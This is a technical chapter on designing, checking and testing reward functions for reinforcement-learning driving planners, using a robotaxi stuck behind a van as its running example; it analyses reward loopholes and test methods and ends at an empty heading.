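Hand calculations cover only a few chosen drives. *Model checking* uses software to search every state a formal model can reach and report a counterexample if any state breaks a stated property. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) applies this method to rewards with CommonUppRoad, a tool that links the model checker UPPAAL to a library of traffic scenarios.

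Gu writes the reward as an *automaton*, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The automaton keeps separate totals for safety, progress and comfort. In normal driving, all three rise at the same rate. If the car gets too close to an obstacle, the automaton switches to an unsafe state, in which the safety total falls and the other two stay constant. Another state reduces the progress total when the car moves away from its goal, and a third reduces the comfort total when the car accelerates or turns too hard. The automaton enters the comfort state only if the car is safe and making progress, so safety takes priority over progress, and progress over comfort.

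The designer can then use UPPAAL to check every reachable state. One check is whether the automaton always enters the unsafe state when the car is too close. Another is whether the weighted sum of the three totals is always zero or less in that state, so that other rewards cannot make up for danger. Gu found wrong weights in this way. In one case, accumulated progress exceeded the penalty for unsafe situations.

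The second question is stricter than it looks because it counts points earned before the danger begins. If the totals start at zero, a car that drives normally for ten seconds enters the unsafe state with 10 points in each total. The weighted sum is then positive for any positive weights, so the property fails. A designer would do better to check how the sum changes after the danger begins.

Gu's automaton also divides the safety total by a large number, such as 100, when a collision happens. If the total is already −50, a collision would raise it to −0.5. A query that checks whether a collision ever increases the reward would expose this fault.

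A successful check proves that the property holds in every state of the model, which no number of test drives can do, but it does not prove that the model matches the road or that a trained policy will drive well. UPPAAL's exhaustive search needs whole numbers, so the tool rounds positions and speeds. When Gu deliberately made the rounding and the sensing interval coarse, the simulated car sometimes came closer to an obstacle than the safe distance, even though a component computed by exhaustive search restricted its actions. With finer settings, this did not happen in 100 simulations.

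The proof also covers only a limited period. In the earlier example, where driving into the van pays off only after 50 seconds of waiting, a check limited to 30 seconds would not detect the problem. In the tool's first version, the computing time for the exhaustive search grew exponentially with the length of the period checked.

Within these limits, the checks run quickly. For a left turn at one junction, the reward queries took less than 20 seconds on a laptop. Two other queries, which check whether any safe path exists and whether one reaches the goal, together took under three seconds. If no such path exists in the model, training is pointless. Gu leaves open how a reward automaton should handle breaking a minor rule to meet a more important objective, which is the choice the taxi faces at the van.

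### Measuring agreement with people

The checks so far find individual faults but do not measure how well a reward matches people's preferences overall. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the *trajectory alignment coefficient* for this. People compare pairs of drives, the designer computes which drive in each pair has the higher return, and the coefficient measures the agreement:

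$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the people and the reward agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only for the people. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Earlier measures needed a known correct reward for comparison or gave only a yes-or-no answer.

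In the driving example, success is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The reward orders the other five of the six pairs correctly, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

That score looks decent even though the reward makes a 10% crash risk acceptable. The coefficient gives every pair equal weight, so a designer should report the safety-critical pairs separately. Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient, as long as the drives in each pair start from the same distribution of situations.

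Eleven practitioners chose between reward functions for a small grid game. With the coefficient, they picked the one that trained the better policy 93% of the time, compared with 65% when they saw only the functions. But the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the same measure that graded the policies, so the coefficient was a strong hint to the right answer.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) later tested the coefficient more realistically. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander, using a person's preferences. Policies trained on rewards from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the group without it. The groups had only six and five members, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Because tuning by hand still took many adjustments,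 an average of 44 with the coefficient and 50 without, the paper also trains reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. In a racing game, these models captured different driving styles better than models trained with the usual method.

How many comparisons a designer needs depends on the task. In the grid game, 12 ranked drives gave nearly the same results as 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used the coefficient to discard poor rewards that a language model had written for the racing game. The coefficient needed about 100 preferences to predict clearly better than chance which trained policy would win a comparison. Ma and colleagues collected at most 40 in their runs, and they concede that the filter probably did little. People agreed with each other on 78.5% of the pairs, so perfect agreement is not a realistic target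 here either.

Benchmark scores need the same scrutiny when a team trains on them. *DriveCritic* (2025) reports that human drivers get nearly full marks for safety on NAVSIM's extended score but lose points for progress and lane keeping, often because they slow down or move over for good reasons. The lane-keeping measure drops to zero if the car is more than half a metre off centre for over two seconds. Under the formula in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), an otherwise perfect drive then loses 12.5 points out of 100. The penalty does not apply if the recorded human driver broke the same rule, but this exemption is available only where such a recording exists.

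*DriveJudge* (2026) tests driving scores by how often they pick the preferred trajectory in 862 pairs. GPT-4 supplied the preferences and people verified them. The test leaves out ambiguous pairs, so a good result would be weak evidence that a score can handle a case as contested as the van.

### A checklist for the van

The first reward in the robotaxi example gave +10 for reaching the end of the street, −0.1 per second of delay, −5 for crossing the line and −100 for a collision. The table applies the checks to this reward in order, for a van that leaves after 60 seconds. All values are illustrative.

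| Check | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The four values leave the step length, discount and end conditions open | Ten steps a second, 0.99 per step; the episode ends on arrival, collision or time-out |
| Missing terms | Nothing covers clearance or being blocked | −25 for too little clearance; −3 after a minute blocked |
| Redundancy | Delay and blockage both penalise a long wait | Cap the delay penalty at 6 |
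| Shaping | The line penalty could be a hint or a requirement | Keep it as a measure of lawfulness |
| Preference order | Squeeze past 9.2, cross 4.5, wait 4.0: wrong | With the new terms: cross 4.5, wait 1.0, squeeze past −15.8 |
| Indifference point | Crossing beats waiting up to one crash in about 31 passes | A crash value of −500,000 moves this to one in about 143,000 |
| Discount | The blockage penalty, a minute ahead, counts for 0.007 points instead of 3 | A factor of 0.9999 keeps 94% of it |
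| Model checking | Hand calculations cover only a few drives | Search all runs of up to ten minutes for one in which squeezing past or hitting the van beats waiting |
| Human preferences | The original reward matches the intended order on one pair of three, a coefficient of −0.33 | Collect at least 100 comparisons and report the dangerous pairs separately |

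## Training the planner and finding loopholes

The reward function determines which drives score best, but how the planner learns to drive also depends on its training. Two teams using the same reward can produce planners that drive differently because they chose different guidance, traffic or starting policies. When a trained taxi misbehaves at the van, its engineers therefore have to check the training as well as the reward.

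### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Suppose a designer gives the taxi one point whenever it moves to a spot from which it can see past the van. The taxi may learn to edge out, drop back and edge out again, collecting a point each time. Potential-based shaping closes this loophole. It gives every state $s$ a score $\Psi(s)$, called the potential, and rewards only the change from one state to the next:

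$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Psi(s') - \Psi(s)$$

The taxi now gains a point (slightly less, after discounting) when it edges out and loses one when it drops back. Over an episode of $n$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n\,\Psi(s_n) - \Psi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only $-\Psi(s_0)$ remains. This amount is the same for every drive from the same starting state, so the shaping cannot change which policy is best. This property, *policy invariance*, holds even for a badly chosen potential, which may slow learning down but can't make a bad policy optimal. The potential must depend only on the state, though, and it must be zero at the end of the episode. (Without a discount, any fixed value at the end will do.)

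### Hierarchical shaping

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, build a priority order into the potential. They sort requirements into safety, a single target (such as completing a lap) and comfort. Each requirement gets a score $r$ between 0 and 1 in every state. Safety scores are either 0 or 1, while the others rise gradually. The potential is

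$$\Psi(s) = \sum_{\varphi} \Big(\prod_{\varphi' \prec \varphi} r(\varphi',s)\Big)\, r(\varphi,s)$$

where $\varphi' \prec \varphi$ means that requirement $\varphi'$ is more important than $\varphi$. With one requirement in each class and scores $S$, $T$ and $C$, this becomes $S + ST + STC$. Halfway along the route, a safe and perfectly comfortable taxi has a potential of $1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2$. If its comfort score drops to 0.4, the potential is 1.7, and after a safety violation it is 0. Comfort thus counts only while the taxi is safe, and its weight grows with progress towards the target.

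The full reward adds the change in potential to a base reward, which is 1 in any state that meets the target and 0 elsewhere. A safety violation ends the episode. In the journal version, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, prove that the best policy under the full reward is also best under the base reward, provided that there is no discount. But the proof never sets the potential at the end of an episode, and here the end points differ. For a taxi that starts with a potential of 1, the undiscounted returns are:

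| Ending | Base reward | Full reward as published | Full reward with zero potential at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives comfortably | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Runs out of time halfway, behind the van | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With the end potential set to zero, the theorem holds, but the reward no longer distinguishes a crash from a time-out. If the van never moves, waiting yields no reward, so both the base reward and the corrected version favour passing it even at a 99% risk of a crash. The published version favours passing only if the chance of success is above one half. That is still far too reckless, but the published version is more cautious than the base reward because the invariance result does not apply to it.

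Berducci's team lists a training discount of 0.99 for four of their eight tasks, but the shaping term omits $\gamma$, so the potentials no longer cancel completely. About 1% of the current potential remains at every step, which means comfort along the way does affect the return. The driving tasks also include requirements on steering commands and how smoothly they change. These commands are actions, and the potential is a function of the state, so the state must record the latest commands for the potential to depend on them.

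A valid potential guides learning towards the best policy under the base reward, but it cannot enforce a priority that the base reward lacks. If the robotaxi must keep its distance from the van, the base reward must include the clearance penalty. The hierarchy can then help the planner learn to keep that distance.

The method nonetheless trained useful policies. When a simulated car had to follow another vehicle, it met the safety and target requirements in 99% of drives, compared with 81% for a weighted sum whose weights halved from class to class. On an empty track, the weighted sum did about as well (75% against 73%). Adding the comfort requirements on that track raised the share of time with smooth control from 32% to 70% but lowered the share above the minimum speed from 89% to 48%. The scheme treats both as comfort requirements and does not rank one above the other. The trained policies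 also ran on race cars at one-tenth scale.

### GigaFlow and reward conditioning

Self-play changes the traffic in which the planner learns. The best-known example is GigaFlow, a simulator and training method from a team at Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train one policy that controls every simulated car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. The policy receives rewards for reaching a goal, avoiding collisions and driving centred and aligned in the lane, and penalties for running red lights or stop signs and exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk.

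At the start, the simulator draws a random set of weights $w$ on these terms for each road user. The policy receives the weights as an input, so it learns $\pi(a \mid s, w)$ instead of $\pi(a \mid s)$, a method called *reward conditioning*. Some simulated drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each is given only its own weights, so a driver beside the van cannot know whether the oncoming driver is likely to brake.

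After training, the developer chooses one set of weights and keeps it fixed, as Rowe and colleagues do with their "careful-driver" setting. The developer can adjust the driving style without retraining, as long as the new weights lie within the range used in training.

The training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The stated cost was less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 in total. Most of those kilometres were uneventful, so the algorithm discarded up to 80% of the steps, those whose outcomes were close to the value network's predictions. Discarding them concentrates learning on rare events, which a high crash penalty alone cannot do.

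Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised planners on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the team judged that five of these were avoidable and the policy's fault. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the team blamed none of them on the policy. An independent review of these judgements would be useful. The nuPlan score doesn't count red-light violations, so a high score is not evidence that a planner stops at red lights.

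GigaFlow's policy averaged more than three million kilometres between incidents in its own simulation, where copies of the same policy drove the other cars. That figure does not carry over to unfamiliar traffic. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, also note that GigaFlow trained on variants of a few synthetic maps, with no construction zones, crashed vehicles or jaywalking pedestrians. Their company, Applied Intuition, has built a competing simulator that includes them, but the criticism applies directly to a city taxi, because no reward can teach a planner to handle a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van if this never happens in training.

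Reward conditioning also doesn't remove the need to choose weights. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out that designers have to search for a good distribution of weights instead of a single good set. The planner never learns to cope with recklessness if too few simulated drivers are reckless, but if too many are, it may learn that passing the van is hopeless.

### Training on the streets of Tartu

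Researchers at the University of Tartu tried to reproduce this approach for a car that they want to run in their own city. Sisask et al. trained on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. Each episode lasted 20 to 40 seconds and placed 32 road users in an area 200 metres square, along with parked vehicles and pedestrians on fixed paths. The reward had eight terms, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $C$ the weight drawn for each driver:

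| Event | Points | Range of $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 | Fixed |
| Hitting another vehicle | $-C(1 + 0.1v)$ | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the road edge | $-C(1 + 0.1v)$ | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a red stop line | $-C$ | 0 to 1 |
| Acceleration above 3 m/s² in any direction | $-C$ per step | 0 to 0.01 |
| Distance from the preferred lane position | About $-C$ per metre and step | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
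| Facing against the lane | Up to $-C$ per step | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Moving along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | Up to +0.00025 per step | Fixed |

A collision ended the drive only for drivers with a collision weight of at least 0.5, and the same threshold applied to hitting the road edge. The preferred lane position varied by up to 30 centimetres either side of the centre. Drivers also earned a tiny bonus for staying close to that position or facing along the lane.

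For the tests, the team set every weight to its maximum, seemingly describing the most careful driver possible. Based on the published distributions, only about one simulated driver in three million in training had all six variable weights in the top tenth of their ranges. The tests therefore relied on the network to combine habits it had mostly learned separately.

The team trained two networks, a simpler one called Deep Sets and a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Both fell well short of GigaFlow:

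| Benchmark | Deep Sets | Transformer | GigaFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA testing routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

The first three rows give CARLA driving scores. On the testing routes, the Transformer completed 84% of the distance and GigaFlow completed 97%, but their infraction multipliers differed more, at 0.41 and 0.95. Rule violations therefore explain most of the gap in driving score on those routes.

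The comparison can't show whether training on the deployment city is a good idea, because none of these benchmarks takes place in Tartu. GigaFlow, by contrast, trained on maps derived from CARLA's. It also used a network ten times as large and 9,500 years of simulated driving, compared with 57 years for the Transformer and 630 for Deep Sets.

### What the violations were

The team watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by the Transformer. In about 84% of them, the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line. The training reward penalises a car whose outline touches a red line, but CARLA also counts a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, so the policy was tested on a different definition from the one it had learned.

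The other 16% or so came from a loophole in the training simulator, where the stop line covers only the lane that leads into the junction. The policy avoided the penalty by steering into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line. A human driver would find this more dangerous than running the light. The team is puzzled that GigaFlow rarely ran red lights, since it seems to have modelled the lights and their penalty in much the same way.

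The researchers also watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, the car had nobody to give way to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14%, about 16 cases, were dangerous because the car failed to stop when it should have. The researchers left out a stop-line penalty because the Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. Most of the violations result from this choice, which may be reasonable in Tartu, but the dangerous ones would be faults at a yield sign too.

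The cars did not follow human conventions for yielding. In 63 constructed encounters on the Tartu map between a car on the main road and one coming from a side road, the cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter. Two copies of a policy can follow any convention that avoids a crash, and the reward does not favour the one in the traffic code. The car stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing and drove in front of 15% of those already walking.

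Several failures resemble the robotaxi's problem with the van. The policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both cars then braked, and neither moved again. Of the 15 collisions with vehicles on the CARLA routes, three happened in the oncoming lane during a pass. Of the 56 Waymax failures, 13% came from leaving too little room beside another vehicle, which is unsurprising because the reward has no clearance term.

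Reward conditioning produced different kinds of driver. Drivers with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only 19% of random pairs of drivers would include such a driver. But raising the road-edge weight above about 0.25 made no difference to behaviour, so a designer who doubled it from 0.5 to 1 would not have made the car more careful.

### Refining an imitation-trained planner

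When reinforcement learning refines a planner trained by imitation, it can erase good behaviour that the reward does not cover. An *imitation penalty* limits this by reducing the reward whenever the planner departs from the recorded action.

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, combine such a penalty with three checks based on the UK Highway Code: a speed suited to conditions, a safe following distance, and priority for pedestrians and cyclists. Their model takes a camera image and a text description of the car's state, and outputs throttle, steering and a written explanation. It first learned from about 20,000 images recorded in CARLA. In the second stage, the algorithm samples four possible actions for each image and projects each one a short time ahead. Software then applies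 the rules, and each action earns

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i + 0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n} - \lVert a - a^* \rVert^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of rules that apply to the scene, $s_i$ is 1 if the action satisfies rule $i$ and −1 if not, and $n_{\text{pass}}$ is the number of rules satisfied. The last term is the imitation penalty, the squared difference between the action $a$ and the recorded action $a^*$. Training makes an action more likely if it scores above the average of its group of four.

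None of the three rules requires the car to follow its lane or reach a destination, so a car standing still on an empty road would satisfy every rule that applied. Only the imitation penalty encourages the model to set off or steer around a bend. Because the penalty applies to each action separately, it does not guarantee a smooth ride or an arrival. Even with the penalty, the most rule-compliant version braked in 38.7% of its decisions on straight stretches, compared with about 30% for the two other versions, and accelerated in only 4%.

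The penalty also determines which faults the model corrects. Correcting one broken rule adds $2.05/n$ to the reward, where $n$ is the number of rules that apply. If only one rule applies, this gain exceeds even the penalty of 1 for changing from full throttle to none. If three apply, the gain is 0.68, and correcting the fault increases the total reward only if the throttle changes by less than about 0.83 of its range. The reward can therefore favour keeping a recorded fault if correcting it takes a drastic change.

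The planner is more likely to keep faults that no rule covers. If the recorded drivers passed too close to parked vans, this reward would penalise the taxi more the further it steered towards a safer path, because none of the three rules covers sideways clearance. The same applies to driving over solid lines or passing cyclists too closely.

In this experiment, the recorded driver was a rule-based program, but it had faults as well. After imitation alone, the model drove at a suitable speed in only 43.6% of the scenes labelled as icy. After rule-based training the figure was 100%. (The team recorded in clear and rainy weather, so the image-reading model that supplied the labels may have mistaken wet roads for ice.)

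The share of rule checks passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. The planner improved most at giving way to vulnerable road users. The best fine-tuned version always slowed down when it had to give way, which the imitation-trained model never did. Dagda's team credits the explicit priority rule, but its ablation suggests that the rule accounts for only a small part of the improvement. When the team retrained the planner without it, violations rose only to 6.1%, far below the original 100%. Removing either of the other rules had nearly the same effect.

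Further imitation may explain much of the gain, since the imitation penalty stayed active during the 15 extra rounds of training. The average steering error against the recorded actions also fell, from 18.7% to 5.4%. A control group with the same extra training but no rules would have separated the effect of the rules from that of imitation. The rule checker that supplied the reward also graded the result, using recorded images rather than a running simulation.

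Comparing each action with a single recorded one works poorly where good drivers differ. If the recorded driver waited behind the van, the penalty counts a careful pass as an error. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) instead trains simulated drivers in self-play and rewards each action by its log-probability under a model of human driving. If some drivers cross the line and others wait, both choices remain acceptable. This method brought the simulated drivers closer to human behaviour than self-play alone did. However, the reward measures how common an action is, so a fault that most drivers share gets a higher reward than the correct behaviour. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) also combines self-play with recorded driving, but only a small amount of it. Sisask's team suggests this approach for yielding,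 which it has not managed to define in a formula.

### Finding the cause of a bad drive

When a trained planner misbehaves, the natural response is to add a penalty. This helps only if the reward caused the problem. A more reliable procedure compares the observed drive with a corrected one that changes as little as possible:

1. Save the scene shortly before the fault, including the traffic, the random seed and any reward weights that the policy receives.
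2. Write a corrected drive by changing only the faulty actions, and let the other road users react to it.
3. Run both versions many times with small variations, such as different speeds for the oncoming car.
4. Compare their average returns, term by term, with the discount and end conditions used in training.

A single run can mislead. Take the first reward in the van example: +10 for arriving, −0.1 per second, −5 for crossing the line and −100 for a collision. The taxi pulls out in front of an oncoming car and gets past, for a return of 4.5. In the corrected drive, it first waits eight seconds for the car to go by, and its return is 3.7. The reward seems to favour the risky pass. But if the repeated runs show a crash in 2% of risky passes, their average return is only 2.3, so the reward favours waiting and the fault lies elsewhere. If the crash rate is 0.5%, the average is about 3.95 and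 the reward really does encourage the risk. (All the figures are illustrative.)

| Finding | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The observed drive earns at least as much as the corrected one | Reward, including its discount and end conditions | The CARLA planner that slowed down at green lights |
| The observed drive is impossible on a real road | Simulator | Early Tartu policies took bends at impossible speeds until the team limited tyre grip |
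| The training and test scores count different events as violations | Mismatched definitions | Most of the Tartu red-light violations |
| The corrected drive earns more, but training lacked such scenes or the policy lacked the necessary information | Training conditions | The Tartu policy stopped in tight bends on CARLA maps, probably because it had never met such bends |
| The corrected drive earns more, and training contained many such scenes | Optimiser, or too little training | Policies trained on Roach's reward that stood still when the mini-batch was large |

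The engineers should check the simulator and the definitions first, because comparing returns is meaningless if the simulator is faulty. To check the training conditions, they count how often similar scenes occurred and compare them with the operational design domain. The Tartu simulator, for instance, draws friction coefficients between 0.7 and 1.3, so the robotaxi's wet road, at 0.4, would never appear in training. No change to the reward could then teach the taxi to brake earlier there.

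Engineers can distinguish between the last two rows of the table by restarting training from the saved scene. If the policy soon learns the corrected behaviour, it had probably not explored that situation enough. With reward conditioning, they can also rerun the scene with other weights. If another setting gets the taxi past the van safely, the network can already produce the necessary behaviour, and the engineers should examine the chosen weights and how well training covered them. *CounterPlay* (2026) uses such reruns for repair, returning to states before a failure and searching for a driving style that succeeds.

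The Tartu bypass shows how much can depend on one detail. With the weights used in the tests, waiting five seconds at a red light forgoes about 0.26 points, mostly for one waypoint. Suppose the bypass takes two seconds in the oncoming lane, 3.5 metres from the centre of the car's own lane. If the simulator still measures position and heading against the car's own lane, the bypass loses about 0.18 points. It then beats waiting, and the reward is at fault. If the simulator switches to the oncoming lane, the car counts as facing the wrong way and loses 0.5 points. In that case waiting scores higher, and the engineers should look for the cause in training. (These estimates leave out the discount.)

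Sisask's team proposes an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, so that the planner no longer gains by avoiding the stop line. This penalty needs the same test for loopholes as the original reward. If it also applied to cars that had entered on green, it would encourage the planner to speed up when the light changed mid-junction. The penalty should therefore depend on the light when the car enters the junction, whichever lane it uses.

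## Testing whether the trained planner keeps the priorities

A planner can earn a high average return and still break the priority order from time to time. Under the revised reward from the checklist, the robotaxi gets 4.5 points for crossing the line and −15.8 for squeezing past the van with too little clearance. Suppose one planner crosses in 99 passes out of 100 and squeezes past in the other, although the oncoming lane is clear every time. It averages about 4.3 points. A second planner always crosses but takes three seconds longer, so it averages 4.2. A tester who compared only returns would choose the first planner, which needlessly breaks the clearance rule in 1% of its passes. (These figures are illustrative.)

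An average return also applies only to the traffic in which the tester measured it. A planner may follow the priority order around the drivers it trained with but violate it around other drivers.

### Scenes that force a choice

Ordinary driving rarely tests a priority order, because the taxi can usually meet every requirement at once. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* makes a related complaint about Val14, a widely used set of nuPlan scenarios, where a rule-based planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions already gets a competitive score. A test of the order needs scenes in which two requirements conflict:

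1. Choose two requirements and build scenes in which the taxi can hardly meet both. Vary the weather, the road layout and the other drivers across the ODD.
2. For each scene, use a search or a reference planner to find the best drive that was achievable.
3. Run the trained planner in the same scene and measure its violations.
4. Count the cases in which it broke the more important requirement needlessly.

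"Needlessly" can have an exact meaning. Let $x$ be the planner's drive, $y$ the reference drive and $r_k$ the violation measure of rule $k$. The planner broke rule $k$ needlessly if

$$r_k(x) > r_k(y) + \varepsilon_k \quad\text{and}\quad r_i(y) \le r_i(x) \text{ for every rule } i \text{ above } k$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon_k$ keeps a centimetre of clearance from counting as a failure. Xiao and colleagues grade finished drives in a similar way.

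The reference planner must use only information that was available to the taxi. If it plans using the fact that an oncoming driver will turn off before reaching the van, a sensible wait by the taxi will look like a fault. Finding a better drive proves that a violation was needless, but the search can miss better drives, so the count of needless violations may be too low.

At the van, the taxi's order is collision, clearance, blockage, line and lost time. Under the earlier illustrative rule, an oncoming car must be at least 71 metres away whenever the taxi is over the line. The pass takes five seconds and covers 20 metres. A car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in that time, so it must be at least 160 metres away when the taxi pulls out. At 70 km/h the figure is 188 metres. This gives four scenes:

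| Oncoming traffic | Best achievable drive | Needless breaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cross at once | Squeezing past (clearance); waiting over a minute (blockage) |
| One car, 180 m away at 50 km/h | Cross at once | The same |
| One car, 180 m away at 70 km/h | Let it go by, then cross | Crossing at once or squeezing past (clearance) |
| A steady stream for two minutes | Wait | Crossing or squeezing past (clearance) |

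Waiting is a fault in the first scene, because the taxi gives the line priority over the blockage rule, but not in the last, where the taxi breaks the blockage rule however well it drives. A tester who only counted violations would treat the two waits alike.

Suppose the tester runs each of the four scenes 1,000 times with small variations, and the planner's only mistakes are squeezing past in 30 of the runs with steady traffic. The failure rate is 0.75% overall but 3% in steady traffic, so the tester should keep the results separate for each type of scene.

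ScenicRules, the benchmark by Chang and colleagues, comes closest to a ready-made set of such scenes. It includes near-accidents reconstructed from collision reports with the help of a language model. In one of the real drives that motivated the benchmark, a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, putting comfort ahead of staying on the correct side of the road.

The benchmark can summarise a drive in an *error value*. For rules ranked in a single order, this is the yes/no weighted sum with a ratio of one half, scaled so that the lowest rule has a weight of 1. Crossing the line scores 2, waiting 5 and squeezing past 8. But waiting scores 5 whether or not the taxi had a better choice. Subtracting the error value of the best achievable drive corrects this, leaving waiting with an excess of 3 when the oncoming lane is empty and 0 in steady traffic.

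### Searching for failures in order of priority

Hand-built scenes contain only the conflicts that somebody thought of. *Falsification* is an automated search for scenes in which a system breaks a stated requirement. For a single requirement, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) treats the search as an optimisation problem of varying the scene to minimise the requirement's robustness value. With several requirements, the search also needs a way to rank failures by severity.

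Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, use a rulebook for this. Their scenes come from short programs that specify a range for each parameter, such as a car's speed or starting position. The search works as follows:

1. Divide the range of each parameter into equal buckets.
2. Choose a bucket for each parameter, draw a random value from it and run the simulation.
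3. Record which requirements the car broke. Keep the result unless an earlier one is worse under the rulebook, and drop any earlier results that it surpasses.
4. Return more often to the buckets that produced the worst failures, without neglecting the rest.

Step 4 borrows a formula from gambling problems in which a player must find the best of several slot machines. The search picks the bucket $j$ with the highest value of

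$$Q_j = \hat\mu_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T_j}}$$

where $\hat\mu_j$ is the share of visits that produced one of the worst failures, $T_j$ is the number of visits and $t$ is the number of simulations so far. After 100 simulations, a bucket with 10 failures in 40 visits scores 0.73, and one with no failures in 5 visits scores 1.36. The search tries the second bucket next because it knows so little about it.

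In the main test, a car and five others approached a junction in CARLA, and the car had to stay at least 5 metres from each of them. When these five requirements had an order, the search found scenes that broke four of them with one simulator and all five with several running in parallel. Without an order, it found scenes that broke three with one simulator and four with several. The team also merged the five into a single requirement that was broken only when all five were, and a standard sampler found no scenes that broke it.

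Ordering the requirements seems to help the search build up to worse failures, though these are single counts, and the five requirements differ only in which car they concern. A scene that breaks all five may also leave the car no way to avoid failure. To test priorities, the search should instead look for the largest excess over the reference drive. Its failure rate can't be used to estimate the rate on the road, because the search deliberately targets failures.

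### Traffic the planner did not train with

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tests whether planners trained by self-play still avoid collisions when other software drives the surrounding cars. The test uses 1,000 highly interactive scenes from Waymo's recordings, chosen for features such as crossing paths, short times to collision and dense traffic. The planner controls one car and is at fault if it drives into a stationary car or a car ahead, touches another car while changing lanes, or hits a pedestrian or cyclist.

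The team trained two planners with the same network design. The simple reward covers only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The complex reward raises the coefficients for collisions and leaving the road from 0.5 to 3 and adds terms for comfort, lane position, speed, reversing and time. Each planner trained for 100 billion steps, counted over all simulated cars. The planner with the simple reward had these results:

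| Who drives the other cars | At-fault collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the planner | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| A self-play policy set to "aggressive" | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| The same policy set to "cautious" | 5.9% | 76.0% |
| A rule-based model (IDM) | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| A model that imitates human drivers (SMART) | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Recorded drives that do not react | 21.2% | 63.7% |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) follows its lane and adjusts its speed to the car in front. The planner caused eight times as many collisions against IDM as against copies of itself. The rates were lower in 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, but still higher against IDM (1.4%) than against copies (0.3%). The 21.2% may partly reflect the limits of log replay.

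More training did not steadily reduce collisions with IDM vehicles, which stayed about ten times as frequent as collisions with copies of the planner. Collisions with copies stayed near zero throughout the run. The complex reward produced the same pattern with an even wider gap. The paper plots these rates as curves and doesn't isolate the cause of the wider gap, which may be the larger penalties, the extra terms or both. Even with a collision coefficient six times as large, the planner's caution did not carry over to unfamiliar drivers.

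The planner did worse in cautious traffic than in aggressive traffic, presumably because hesitant drivers are less like the ones it trained with. When the reward-conditioned policy drove the test car among IDM drivers, it also collided slightly more often on its cautious setting than on its normal one. The team suggests that hesitating in dense traffic can itself lead to dangerous encounters. Testers therefore can't assume that a setting labelled cautious is the safest.

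One hybrid planner uses a rule-based planner whenever that planner has an acceptable plan. Otherwise, it simulates the learned policy's eight most likely actions for one second and picks the best. This reduced the at-fault rate against IDM from 4.0% to 0.5%, but the hybrid reached the goal in 66.7% of scenes, compared with 80.2% for the learned planner alone.

These results concern the taxi's highest priorities. The benchmark doesn't establish whether a collision was avoidable, and it has no traffic lights or stop signs, so it can't be used to test whether a planner keeps the lower priorities. Testing the van would require running the same four scenes under each traffic model.

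### When the test score was also the reward

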